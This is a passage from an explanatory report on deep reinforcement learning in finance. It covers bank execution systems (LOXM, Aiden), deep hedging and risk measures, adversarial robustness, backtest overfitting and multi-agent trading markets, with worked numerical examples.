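JPMorgan began testing LOXM in Europe in early 2017 and reportedly extended it worldwide at the end of that year, according to *Exploring data with AI* (2018), an article from the futures industry association FIA. RBC launched Aiden in October 2020 for US and Canadian shares, with the VWAP as its benchmark. According to RBC Borealis' *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden Arrival* (2022), a second version followed two years later that aims at the arrival price, the market price when the order comes in.

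The table compares the two designs. The LOXM details come from a talk by JPMorgan's Vacslav Glukhov, as summarised in Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018), and the Aiden details come from RBC Borealis.

| | LOXM, by JPMorgan's account | Aiden, by RBC's account |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Place limit orders to carry out a client's share order | Carry out a client's share order within a set time |
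| Inputs | Bid and ask prices, and the volume available on both sides | Several hundred features of the market and of Aiden's own recent actions |
| Actions | The size, price and lifetime of each order | A level of aggressiveness, from withdrawing orders to trading immediately |
| Reward | Efficiency of execution, without a stated formula | The difference between the market VWAP and the prices achieved |
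| Training | Simulated orders, executions and market impact; a standard value-based method | A simulated market based on past trades; PPO |

These descriptions are credible, but the banks' claims about performance are less so, because neither bank gave figures. JPMorgan said that LOXM far outperformed both manual and automated methods in trials, as Pulse Nigeria reported at the time. RBC's launch announcement, published in Markets Media as *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020), claims a significant reduction in slippage, the gap between the benchmark price and the price obtained. In the same announcement, an RBC manager said that Aiden recognised the sudden market changes during the COVID-19 pandemic and adapted to them. This would be valuable evidence of how deep reinforcement learning handles a changing environment, but checking it would require comparing Aiden's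 slippage with an ordinary algorithm's over the same weeks.

It is also unclear whether Aiden keeps learning while it trades. In *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, the RBC executive James Hilton writes that it learns from its performance both during and after a trade. RBC Borealis describes training Aiden in a simulator and using a recurrent network, which passes a summary of earlier steps to the next decision. A policy with such a memory can respond to a turbulent market even if its parameters are fixed, so "adapting in real time" could mean either updating the parameters or only using the memory. This matters because the instabilities of training can affect a client's order only if Aiden keeps learning while it trades.

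Aiden's trading algorithms are probably still in use. American Banker's *RBC says its focus on AI is paying dividends* (2026) and the *Artificial intelligence* page on RBC's website both describe Aiden as a trading platform that uses deep reinforcement learning. But in an October 2026 press release, RBC also uses the name for a platform that all 8,000 employees of its capital markets division have, with tools that draft research reports and assemble pitchbooks. Those tools run on language models, according to NVIDIA's *RBC Capital Markets Advances Research and Banking Capabilities With Agentic AI*, so the growth in Aiden's users is not evidence that more trading now relies on reinforcement learning.

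LOXM's status is less certain, as public reporting on it seems to stop after 2018. JPMorgan did retire a related system for currency trading, a deep neural network for algo execution (DNA), which it launched in 2019 to choose how to place orders. Markets Media's *JPMorgan readies next gen FX algos* mentions both simulated data and reinforcement learning in DNA's design. According to WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, the bank phased DNA out because of its complexity and problems with interpreting data, and turned to simpler models that were easier to explain to clients. The bank didn't mention erratic trading as a reason.

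### Why execution is one of the safer uses

The client has already decided which share to trade, how many, and whether to buy or sell, which limits how much an unstable policy can lose. In the example, a policy that doubled the shortfall would cost the fund another 600 on a purchase of 500,000. An agent that chooses its own positions could lose a large part of the 500,000.

The order also ends within hours or days, and the damage usually ends with it. Every purchase reduces the number of shares left to buy, so later decisions have less and less at stake. Small errors therefore have less chance to grow as they did in the simulated walking robots, even though an algorithm can make many decisions. One that reconsiders its options every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 200 moves in a game of Go, according to *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic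 trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018).

Hard limits on the actions, such as those JPMorgan places on LOXM, also help. Aiden's network only picks a level of aggressiveness, and separate software turns this into an order. If a tiny change in the inputs tips the choice from waiting to buying immediately, the client pays the gap between the bid and ask prices, which comes to 10 for a piece of 500 shares and a gap of 0.02. Aiden also draws its action at random from the network's probabilities, so a small input change that would make a greedy policy switch actions might only move an action's probability from 51 to 49 per cent.

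Perhaps the greatest advantage is that a bank can test its policy by randomly assigning similar orders to the old and new algorithms and comparing the costs. No hospital could do this so freely. However, if the slippage of individual orders has a standard deviation of 50 basis points, the rule of thumb used earlier for random seeds (16σ²/δ²) gives 40,000 orders per algorithm to detect an improvement of 1 basis point. A large broker could collect that many, though perhaps not before the market had changed.

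Small errors that all go in the same direction are harder to contain than occasional bad orders. An error of 1 basis point across 10 billion of trades adds up to 1 million. A fault that affects many orders at once could also disturb the market, which is one reason regulators impose duties on firms that run trading algorithms.

### What the developers find difficult

Bacoyannis and colleagues, all at JPMorgan, write that their simulated markets reproduce some but not all properties of real ones. The market's response to the agent is the hardest to reproduce. The simplest simulator replays recorded prices, which don't react to the agent's trades. If the agent buys the 500 shares on offer at 166.00, the recording shows the same 500 shares again a second later. The agent could "buy" 10,000 shares at 166.00 in twenty seconds and would learn that large orders cost nothing extra. In the real market,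 each purchase would push the price up.

Vyetrenko and Xu (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution*, therefore trained their agent in a simulator that generates a market response from historical data. That response is still an estimate, because public order data are anonymous and incomplete, and a single order can change what everyone else does next. According to *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data* (2024), reinforcement learning is least effective in this setting, which combines extreme sensitivity to single events with partial information. People also learn from their losses. As the fund manager Ernest Chan told FIA, "If you beat someone, that person won't trade the same next time."

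Training was also unstable. Bacoyannis and colleagues report that agents forgot good behaviour during training, and that there was little guarantee of success when the objective kept changing. They had better results with parameter search, which tries many settings of a policy on simulated orders and keeps the ones that score well. This avoids bootstrapping but brings back the problem of picking the best seed, because a setting can score well by luck. The researchers tested each setting on fewer simulated orders to save computing time, which makes a lucky winner more likely.

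RBC Borealis calls the basic policy gradient method "notoriously unstable", but RBC stayed with gradient methods and added safeguards. Aiden uses a second network to predict the total reward, and learns from the difference between the prediction and the result, which varies less than the result alone. PPO then limits how far a single update can move the policy. With a limit of 20 per cent, for example, once an update has raised an action's probability from 0.30 to 0.36, there is nothing to gain from raising it further. To make one policy work for many shares, the developers also express prices and volumes relative to what is normal for each share.

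Both banks found average reward too crude a goal. Suppose one execution policy always costs 10 basis points, while another has a 90% chance of costing 5 and a 10% chance of costing 45. The second is cheaper on average, at 9 basis points, but a client may well prefer the first. Bacoyannis and colleagues propose ranking policies by their certainty equivalent, the fixed cost that a client would find just as bad as the uncertain one. One way to calculate it is to penalise costs exponentially by averaging e^(0.05 × cost) over the outcomes, taking the natural logarithm and dividing by 0.05. The second policy then has a certainty equivalent of about 14.9 basis points, so it ranks below the first, whose certainty equivalent is 10.

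RBC Borealis' *Reinforcement learning challenges in the real-world* combines this idea with two others. The researchers trained several value tables in parallel and favoured actions on which the tables agreed. In one version they also trained an adversary that tried to lower the agent's return and make it more variable. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. When tested against the adversary, the agent that had trained against it had a ratio of 0.93, and the one that hadn't had a ratio of 0.53. When tested with traders who acted at random instead, the ratios were 1.07 and 0.95. The first test favours the agent that had already faced the adversary, and Gleave and colleagues' runner showed that such training can help little against a new opponent, so the smaller gain in the second test is probably the better guide. These agents used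 tables rather than deep networks and traded only in a simulator, so the results aren't direct evidence about Aiden.

Banks must also be able to explain what an algorithm did. Glukhov said that clients and regulators would not accept "that's what the machine tells us" as a reason. JPMorgan's second-generation system has separate policies for patient and aggressive orders, and a higher-level policy that combines them, partly because smaller parts are easier to understand. Vyetrenko and Xu expressed their whole policy as a small decision tree that a person can read. RBC built a tool, Aiden Insights, that its staff use to explain the algorithm's decisions to clients. A readable rule lets a developer see where the decision boundaries lie, although an explanation won't prevent input sensitivity.

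### Deep hedging

A bank that sells an option takes on risk and usually tries to remove it. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will cost either 110 or 90 tomorrow. The bank sells a client the right to buy the share at 100 tomorrow, so it will owe the client 10 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. The bank charges 5 for the option and buys half a share. If the price rises, the bank gains 5 on the half share, which together with the client's 5 covers the 10 it owes. If the price falls, it loses 5 on the half share, which the client's 5 offsets. The bank breaks even either way, so this is a perfect hedge.

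Real prices can take many values, and the bank has to adjust its holding repeatedly until the option expires. Banks normally calculate the holding from the Greeks, which measure how an option's value responds to prices and other quantities in a classical model such as Black–Scholes. Hans Buehler, then at JPMorgan, argued in the podcast *Hans Buehler on deep hedging and the advantages of data-driven approaches* that these methods have trouble accounting for trading costs. If every adjustment costs money, it can be better to keep a slightly wrong holding for a while.

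Buehler, Lukas Gonon and colleagues introduced deep hedging as an alternative in 2018. At each step, a neural network receives the market information so far and outputs the number of shares to hold. At the end, the profit or loss is:

premium received + sum of (holding × next price change) − payout to the client − trading costs

The developer runs the network on thousands of simulated price paths and adjusts its parameters to make the outcomes less risky. Like reinforcement learning, this produces a policy for a series of decisions. But the simulated prices usually don't depend on the network's trades, so the computer can work out directly how each parameter affects the final result. The method needs no value function or bootstrapping, so it avoids the feedback that destabilises deep Q-networks, but its reliance on the simulator is its main weakness.

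JPMorgan has used machine learning to hedge part of its book of ordinary index options. WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan Turns to Machine Learning for Options Hedging* reports that this could cut hedging costs by up to 80 per cent for some derivatives, a figure based on the bank's own account. In October 2021 the bank began testing deep hedging on cliquets, options whose terms reset on a schedule. *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics* reports that the bank expected full use within months, but the bank doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed that this happened.

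### Measuring the risk of a hedge

Minimising the average loss would be a poor goal for a hedge, since the purpose is to avoid the rare large losses. A common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. Take ten equally likely losses:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 20

The mean is 3.2. The worst fifth consists of 5 and 20, so the CVaR at the 80 per cent level is 12.5. To train a network on this, developers use an equivalent formula:

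CVaR = minimum over m of [ m + average of max(loss − m, 0) / 0.2 ]

With m = 5, only the loss of 20 exceeds m, by 15. The average excess over all ten cases is 1.5, and 5 + 1.5/0.2 = 12.5. Training adjusts m together with the network's parameters. The exponential penalty in the execution example is another common choice, called the entropic risk measure.

CVaR measures only the worst losses, and a simulator has the least data on the paths that produce them. If the largest loss in the example should have been 30 instead of 20, the mean rises by 1 but the CVaR rises by 5, to 17.5. However, *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions* (2026) points out that if a bank ignores risk and compares policies by cost alone, a policy that hardly hedges can look best because it incurs almost no trading costs. The paper therefore ranks policies by cost only within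 a limit on how much risk they leave.

### How a false trend turns a hedge into a bet

A network trained to reduce risk will also exploit any trade that looks profitable in the simulator. Suppose a share's price is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 each day, but the simulator was fitted to a period of rising prices and makes it rise 60 per cent of the time. If the network already has a perfect hedge, holding one more share for 100 days gains an average of 20 in the simulator but nothing in the real market.

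In the simulator, the extra share earns 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.8, and it earns about 6 in the worst fifth of cases. Adding it improves the CVaR, so the network keeps adding shares until trading costs or a position limit stop it. In the real market, the extra share earns nothing on average and loses about 14 in the worst fifth of cases. A network with 100 extra shares would lose about 1,400 in those cases, and its risk measure would not have shown this risk. A backtest on the same rising period would seem to confirm the bet.

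Practitioners know about the problem. *Deep hedging*, a topic page of the trade publication Risk.net, lists articles on the importance of "de-trending" training data and on removing apparent free profits from simulated data. One method changes how much each simulated path counts. In the example, giving each upward step a weight of 5/6 and each downward step a weight of 5/4 makes both equally likely again, so the extra share stops looking attractive. The correction may also remove a real trend, but a hedge isn't supposed to profit from trends. The correction won't remove other errors, such as price swings that are too small.

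### Hedging in a market that differs from the simulator

The half share from the earlier example is a perfect hedge only if the price moves by 10 in either direction. If the price falls by 20 instead, the bank loses 10 on the half share and keeps the 5 from the client, which leaves it with a loss of 5. The network learned the hedge that its training rewarded, so more training in the same simulator wouldn't help. This is environment change, probably the most important kind of instability in deep hedging.

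He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, found that small adversarial changes to price paths significantly worsened the performance of standard deep hedging. They adapted the adversarial perturbations used in image classification. Their attack limits the root mean square of the shifts across all paths, so it can shift a path more where doing so raises the hedging loss most, rather than shifting every path by the same amount. Suppose a shift of one unit in the worst direction raises the loss by 1 on one path and by 7 on another. Shifting both by 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.4. Shifting the first by 0.02 and the second by 0.14 has the same root mean square but raises the average loss by 0.5.

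The remedy is to train on the shifted paths. The algorithm repeatedly searches for a damaging shift within the budget and adjusts the network to handle it. With training sets of 5,000 to 100,000 paths, the resulting strategies consistently did better than standard ones on new data and in markets that differed from the training model. They also performed well on real market data, including periods of market change.

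These results are more encouraging than those from Atari, where adversarial training often only moved the sensitivity elsewhere. Different training goals may explain this. Korkmaz studied training meant to keep the policy's action the same, whereas He and colleagues train directly on the financial loss, so the network can change its action whenever that helps. Training on shifted paths probably also keeps the network from relying on chance patterns in a small data set, which would help even without an attacker.

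*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) adds that the training data may be out of date before anyone perturbs them. A developer with 100 past periods can weight them all equally or use only the latest 20, which gives a noisier estimate but avoids the older data. The paper combines both effects in one bound on the distance between the training data and the next period. If the market changes by at most ϱ per period, then in one version of the bound the possible error from old data is about 58ϱ for all 100 periods and 12ϱ for the latest 20. The method gives more weight to recent data when the market changes faster.

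Their adversary can also make bad paths more likely, as well as shift them. Suppose it may change the probabilities of the ten losses in the CVaR example by up to 20 per cent in root mean square. Its best move is then to raise the probability of the loss of 20 from 10 to about 15.8 per cent and lower the others or leave them nearly unchanged, which raises the mean loss from 3.2 to about 4.4. Training against changed probabilities forces a network to avoid widely spread losses, while training against shifted paths forces it to be less sensitive to the exact path. Combining both brought the largest gains in simulated markets whose rules changed over time.

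Other researchers alter the simulator itself. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) reviews several such methods. One draws the simulator's parameters at random during training, which can make the strategy overly conservative because the network has to prepare for every market, including the worst. Buehler and colleagues (2025) divide the simulated paths into small batches and train on those with the highest losses. Another group sorts historical paths into clusters, builds a mixture of simulators from them and trains a strategy that accounts for the uncertainty between the simulators.

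Someone still has to set the budget, meaning how different the real market might be. Too small a budget leaves the network fragile, while too large a budget makes the bank pay for protection against markets that never occur. Schneider and colleagues' guarantee for the next period depends on ϱ, the largest change possible in a single step, and on the past paths being independent of one another. If a developer estimates ϱ from calm years, the change on the first day of a crash may exceed it.

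## Stock and cryptocurrency agents trained on past prices

Unlike execution algorithms, many research agents choose what to buy and sell. Published results on these agents come mostly from backtests, and there is little public evidence of live trading.

### What the agent sees and does

The developers of FinRL, an open-source framework for financial reinforcement learning, run public contests with standard tasks. *Revisiting Ensemble Methods for Stock Trading and Crypto Trading Tasks* (Holzer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 and 2024 contests, in which agents traded either the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index or Bitcoin.

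In the stock task, the state contains the agent's cash, the price and current holding of each stock, and several technical indicators per stock, such as moving averages, which summarize recent prices. With 30 stocks and six indicators for each, the state has 1 + 30 × (2 + 6) = 241 numbers. By the √n rule from the Atari experiments, a change in the worst direction could have about 16 times the effect of a typical random one.

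The action is how many shares of each stock to buy or sell. In other designs, the agent sets portfolio weights, the percentage of its money in each asset. The reward is the change in the total value of cash and shares after costs. Suppose an agent has 1,000 in cash and 10 shares worth 50 each, for a total of 1,500. It buys 10 more shares, pays a fee of 1, and the price rises to 51. It now has 499 in cash and shares worth 1,020, for a total of 1,519, so the reward is 19.

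The agent can replay the recorded days any number of times, but there is only one record of how prices moved in 2020. Holzer and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of the Bitcoin market at once on a graphics processor, which raised the number of training samples from about 66 to 115,000 per second. This makes each update less noisy, but all the samples came from the same twelve days of prices. The researchers also randomly rescaled prices by up to 1 per cent to add variety, but this preserves the trends, so it probably adds little new information.

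### Run-to-run variation and ensembles

Holzer and colleagues measured how much the results vary by training and testing three kinds of agent ten times on daily data for the Dow shares from 2020 to 2023. The agents used PPO, SAC and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an older method for continuous actions. Each agent trained on 30 days of data and traded for the next 5, and then the window moved forward. Cumulative returns varied widely for all three methods. An ensemble that averaged the three agents' action probabilities had about half the standard deviation of its members.

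If three returns are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√3, or 58 per cent of σ. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the result is σ√((1 + 2ρ)/3), which is 82 per cent of σ when ρ is 0.5. The reduction to about half therefore suggests that the agents' good and bad runs were almost unrelated.

Averaging makes the result steadier but doesn't make it better on average. In a longer test over almost three years, Holzer and colleagues compared single agents with ensembles of different sizes:

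| | Cumulative return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 63.4% | 1.55 | 10.0% |
| DDPG alone | 63.2% | 1.47 | 13.2% |
| SAC alone | 50.6% | 1.27 | 12.0% |
| Ensemble, 1 agent of each type | 62.6% | 1.48 | 9.0% |
| Ensemble, 5 of each type | 58.8% | 1.33 | 11.3% |
| Ensemble, 10 of each type | 46.9% | 1.11 | 12.3% |
| Dow Jones index | 19.0% | 0.47 | 21.9% |

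PPO alone had the highest return and Sharpe ratio, although both are attributed to the ensemble in one passage of the paper. The smallest ensemble had the smallest fall from a peak. The larger ensembles did worse, although more averaging should have made them steadier. Chance may explain this, because most of the gaps between the agents' annual Sharpe ratios are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.6 here (roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years).

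The weights these ensembles give their agents are also noisy. Each weight depends on the agent's Sharpe ratio over a five-day validation period. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from five days has a standard error of about √(252/5), or 7, while the agents' ratios over the whole test were between 1 and 2, so the weights must reflect luck far more than skill.

In the Bitcoin task, three variants of the deep Q-network voted on each trade. Holzer and colleagues justify voting with Condorcet's theorem. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time and the voters are independent, a majority vote of three is right 57 per cent of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 84 per cent. But agents that learn from the same prices aren't independent. Ensembles of different sizes, the largest with ten agents of each type, had identical results on every measure, which Holzer and colleagues attribute to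 the agents choosing the same actions. All the ensembles returned 0.66 per cent, compared with 0.34 to 0.48 per cent for single agents and 0.74 per cent for holding Bitcoin. The test lasted 45 minutes, so it is weak evidence of which would do best over a month.

### When the market changes

An ensemble can't help much if a change in the market misleads all of its members. Suppose that for several years, on the day after a fall, a share's price rises by 1 per cent with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls by another 1 per cent. Buying after a fall earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per cent on average before costs. If the two probabilities are then reversed, every agent that learned from the earlier years and hasn't been retrained keeps buying after falls and loses 0.2 per cent on average. Trading costs of 0.1 per cent would reduce the earlier profit to 0.1 per cent and increase the later loss to 0.3 per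 cent.

The change is also hard to notice. After 25 of these trades, the policy has lost about 5 per cent before costs, but there is still a 15 per cent chance that rises have outnumbered falls. Retraining on recent data, as the FinRL agents do, can also introduce errors. A window of 30 days might contain 15 falls, and an agent that estimates the pattern's direction from those 15 cases will be wrong 21 per cent of the time even if the pattern hasn't changed. A longer window reduces the noise but includes more outdated data, the same trade-off that Schneider and colleagues found in hedging.

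Traders call a period in which such patterns hold steady a market regime. In a review of 167 articles, *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025) conclude that strategies tuned to one period often fail in a later one. They blame changes in regulation, technology and the wider economy, as well as other traders' algorithms, which reduce the profits of any popular strategy. They also report that including a recession in the training data made no significant difference (p = 0.60). But their statistical findings are less convincing than their qualitative conclusion, because they validated them on synthetic data that they had designed to reproduce the patterns in the literature, which can't independently confirm them.

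Supporters of learning agents can reply that fixed formulas also fail when the market changes, and that an agent can be retrained without anyone working out a new formula. Brini and Tantari (2021) compared the two in simulated markets where a formula gives the best possible strategy. After about half of their training, 20 deep Q-network agents came close to the formula's profit on average, while agents that used ordinary Q-learning with a table barely reached half of it. The researchers then made extreme price moves more common or clustered volatile days together, so that the formula was no longer optimal, and the deep agents usually matched or beat its profit. PPO coped better than the deep Q-network with clustered volatility, although its results varied more between agents in the basic market.

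This shows that deep reinforcement learning can find a profitable pattern when one exists and data are plentiful. Brini and Tantari trained their Q-network agents on up to 300,000 time steps, or about 1,200 years of daily prices. The agents also trained in each new kind of market, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can adjust when the market changes during trading.

*Detecting and adapting to crisis pattern with context based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent meant to recognise a change from its inputs. The agent divided money between three existing investment strategies and cash. Besides past returns, it observed indicators of overall market conditions, such as an index of investors' risk aversion and the correlation between shares and bonds. It trained on data from 2010 to 2015 and was tested on data from January 2018 to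 March 2020.

For most of the test, the agent kept its money in the strategy that turned out best. It moved to cash during the COVID-19 crash and returned to the market at the end of March, but it had also moved to cash in late 2019, when there was no crisis. Memory-free averages over a fixed window could hardly have reacted as fast, so the extra inputs may well be useful. But a test with one crash can't show how reliably the agent would recognise other crashes or how often it would raise false alarms.

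### Backtest overfitting

Benhamou and colleagues' agent was also one of 32 variants, which differed in features such as the reward, the network type and whether the agent knew its previous allocation. The best returned 8.8 per cent a year in the test period. Reassuringly, many of the others also beat the best single strategy, but reporting the best of 32 variants inflates the result, just as reporting the best of five seeds does.

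A Sharpe ratio measured over the 2.25 years of this test has a standard error of about 0.67. If 32 independent strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best result is on average about 2.07 standard errors above zero, or a Sharpe ratio of 1.4. The real variants shared their data and much of their design, so their results were correlated and the bias from picking the best one was presumably smaller.

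This is backtest overfitting, in which the selected strategy fits accidents of the past that won't recur. Supervised learning has the same problem, but reinforcement learning gives developers unusually many chances to find a policy that did well by luck. A developer who tries five seeds, four rewards and five learning rates has 100 policies to choose from. If they are all worthless and independent, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 over the same period.

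A separate test period helps only if the developer uses it once. A developer who sees a poor test result, changes the reward and tries again is also using the test period to choose between versions of the agent.

The best-known check for overfitting comes from David Bailey and colleagues, whose work Hoque and colleagues cite. The developer divides the history into blocks, selects the variant that performs best on half of them, and then checks whether it ranks in the bottom half of variants on the remaining blocks. The developer repeats this for every possible choice of selection blocks. The share of cases in which the selected variant ranks in the bottom half estimates the probability of backtest overfitting. With four blocks, for example, there are six ways to choose two for selection. If the selected variant ranks in the bottom half in three of the six cases, picking the best variant was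 no better than picking one at random.

Bailey's group found that ordinary backtests often inflate performance, according to Hoque and colleagues, who consider the problem acute in reinforcement learning. Stricter methods remove training days that overlap with the test period, but Hoque and colleagues doubt that these methods are enough for complex agents. There is only one market history, however a developer divides the data, and the data may be biased. For instance, a backtest on today's Dow Jones companies leaves out those the index has dropped.

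Testing agents on several separate periods at least shows how much the choice of best agent depends on the period. *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Hêche, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven trading agents on European gas contracts in four periods of 90 days, retraining them each time with the same settings. A different agent did best in each period. One version of the deep Q-network made a profit of 1,274 in the first period and a loss of 4 in the last. The paper's main result, that one method beat every ordinary deep Q-network by at least 32 per cent, is an average over the four periods.

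Publication may add another selection effect. Holzer and colleagues point out that anyone with a really profitable agent has good reason to trade with it privately, and that a strategy may stop working once it is public. They suggest cryptographic proofs that would let an investment fund verify an agent's backtest without seeing the agent. Such a proof could show that the result is genuine, but not how many other backtests the developer discarded.

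### Trades that work only in the simulator

An agent can also learn to profit from mistakes in the simulator. In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, Saidd (2026) argues that many currency trading simulators leave out costs or the rules on borrowed money, and that some policies are profitable only because of these omissions.

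A common mistake is to let the agent trade at a price it has already seen. Suppose good news lifts a price to 100.0 by the end of an hour, and the next available price is 100.3. If the simulator shows the agent the closing price and then lets it buy at that price, the agent gains 0.3 per cent that no real trader could have had. This is more than the 0.2 per cent edge in the earlier example. In Saidd's simulator, the agent sees the closing price, trades at the next opening price and pays all the usual costs, including interest on positions held overnight. A policy that traded at random made 13,728 trades and lost 35 per cent, while buying euros and holding them lost 1 per cent. Most of the difference must be costs, so random trading would have looked harmless in a simulator that left them out.

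Saidd then trained agents on hourly euro–dollar prices with seven versions of the reward. The first rewarded only profit, and the others added terms such as penalties for volatility or frequent trading. Returns ranged from 12 to 57 per cent and did not rise steadily as Saidd added terms. The profit-only agent returned 28 per cent. Giving the agent three possible actions instead of ten lowered the return from 57 to 33 per cent but raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.77 to 2.43.

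These returns come from the same data that the agents trained on, so they don't predict future profit. They do suggest that returns depend strongly on which reward a developer chooses, and a developer could defend any of these. But Saidd used a single random seed, so part of the range may be random variation between runs.

Even with realistic costs, recorded prices don't react to the agent's trades, a problem that also affects order execution. Hoque and colleagues warn that ignoring this leads to poor strategies, especially for large or very frequent trades.

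### Training for the worst market

Someone may also change the market deliberately to mislead an agent. Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, assumed an attacker who trades in the same market and can see the market's current state and the agent's decisions, but not the agent's code, network or training method. In a simulated stock market, the attacks reduced a simple agent's profits by 139 per cent on average, so it lost money. They reduced profits by 94 per cent for an ensemble and 86 per cent for an agent from an industrial partner. On a real exchange, where public order data are anonymous, an attacker would find it harder to tell which decisions were the agent's.

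One way to prepare for such changes, whether or not anyone intends them, is to train the policy for the worst market it might face. If V(π, m) is the expected total reward of policy π in market m, the developer looks for

π* = arg max over π of [ min over m of V(π, m) ]

The inner minimum is a policy's result in the market where it does worst, and the outer maximum is the best of these worst results across all policies. In the earlier example, there are two possible markets, one where prices tend to recover after a fall and one where they tend to keep falling. Buying after every fall earns 0.2 per cent in the first and loses 0.2 per cent in the second, so its worst result is −0.2. Staying in cash earns nothing in either, so its worst result is 0. A third policy estimates from recent prices which market it is in, then bets on a rise or a further fall. If it is right 70 per cent of the time,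 it earns 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08 per cent in both markets and is the best of the three. If the agent could not tell the markets apart, the best choice would be to stay in cash, which avoids losses but means the agent never trades.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, built a trading agent on this principle. They trained a neural network to generate artificial price histories from 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. An adversary shifts these indicators to minimise the trading agent's profit. The agent can't see the shifts, but another network estimates the state of the market from what the agent does see. Training could easily become unstable because each side keeps adapting to the other, so each trains against an average of its opponent's past policies.

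The researchers tested the method on nine exchange-traded funds that follow commodities, currencies or US shares. They used data up to 2017 for training, 2018 to 2020 for tuning and 2021 to 2024 for the test. The averages over the nine funds were as follows:

| | Annual return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding the fund | −0.2% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary deep Q-network | 9.7% | 25.5% |
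| Adversary but no market generator | 8.9% | 20.6% |
| Market generator with random shifts, no adversary | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Full method | 16.5% | 17.8% |

The full method had the highest return on seven of the nine funds. Comparing the last two rows gives the best estimate of the adversary's effect, which is to add 4.4 percentage points of annual return and make falls smaller. Without the generator, the adversary disturbed the agent's observations directly, and the agent became very cautious. On the gold fund, its portfolio never fell more than 2.8 per cent from a peak but earned only 1.4 per cent a year.

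These are good results for a backtest. The method improved both return and risk, although one might expect a robust policy to give up some profit. The researchers found the advantage statistically significant across the nine funds, but three of the funds follow overlapping groups of US shares, and the comparison doesn't measure differences between training runs. For the fund that tracks the British pound, the published results list identical figures for the version without an adversary and for an unrelated method, which looks like a copying error. The paper also presents the method as reliable in events like the COVID-19 pandemic, but the 2020 crash fell in the tuning period. The harshest test conditions were probably those of 2022, when interest rates rose quickly.

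### Asking the agent to avoid risk

A simpler option is to keep the historical data and change the objective. Hêche and colleagues trained agents to maximise the CVaR of their rewards, which is the average reward in the worst cases and is also used in deep hedging. This too is a max-min problem, because maximising the average of the worst fifth of outcomes is the same as maximising the expected reward when an adversary can make any outcome up to five times as likely.

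An ordinary deep Q-network can't do this, because it estimates only the average future reward. Hêche and colleagues used distributional reinforcement learning, in which the network estimates the probabilities of different total rewards. They then measured how often each agent held a large position in a volatile market, as a percentage of how often the riskiest permitted policy would have.

With a method called C51, an agent that maximised the average reward took large positions 43 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for one that considered only the worst tenth of outcomes. The decline wasn't smooth, as the figure was 22 per cent for the worst half of outcomes but 35 per cent for the worst three tenths. But with another method, QR-DQN, an agent trained on the worst seven tenths of outcomes took large positions more often than one trained on the average, at 67 per cent compared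 with 50.

The figures behind these averages also varied widely between test periods. The most cautious C51 agent took no such risks in two of the four periods and almost none in a third, but its figure for the other was 53 per cent. Hêche and colleagues calculated profits without trading costs, so it is unclear how much any of these agents would have earned.

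## Markets where many traders learn at once

A backtest treats prices as a recording. In a live market, prices depend on what everyone else does, and some of the other traders may be learning too. Write π_t(b | s) for the probability that the others take the actions b in state s at time t. A single agent then faces these transition probabilities:

P_t(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of [ π_t(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b) ]

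The last factor represents the rules of the market, which may never change. The other traders' policies change as they learn, so P_t changes too. The learners cause this change in the environment themselves, whereas a new market regime can also have an outside cause, such as a rise in interest rates.

A policy that makes money when one agent uses it can lose money when many do. Suppose buying after a fall earns 0.2 per cent, and each agent that buys raises the price they all pay by 0.05 per cent. One agent earns 0.15 per cent, four break even, and six lose 0.1 per cent each, although all six passed the same backtest. If they learn from the losses and stop buying, the trade becomes profitable again, and they may all resume buying at once. Freezing the policies would end this cycle, but the six agents would keep buying at a loss.

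Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, studied this problem in a simulated market for ten US shares, where prices respond to the agents' orders. They based the demand of ordinary investors on real data. Each agent used DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to divide its money between one share and a riskless asset. The researchers compared the agents with ideal traders who know exactly how the market works.

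The agents learned to trade in the right direction and made the market more efficient. But when there were more of them, or they controlled more money, they took positions that were too large and earned less than the ideal profit. This happened because the agents explored by making random trades, which added noise to one another's results. Suppose each agent's random trades typically move the price by 0.1 per cent, and each agent is trying to detect an effect of 0.2 per cent. With nine rivals, an agent's results contain about 0.3 per cent of extra noise, which is larger than the effect. Gufler and colleagues conclude that tests on fixed historical data may overstate how well such agents trade.

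### A simulated market with two speculators

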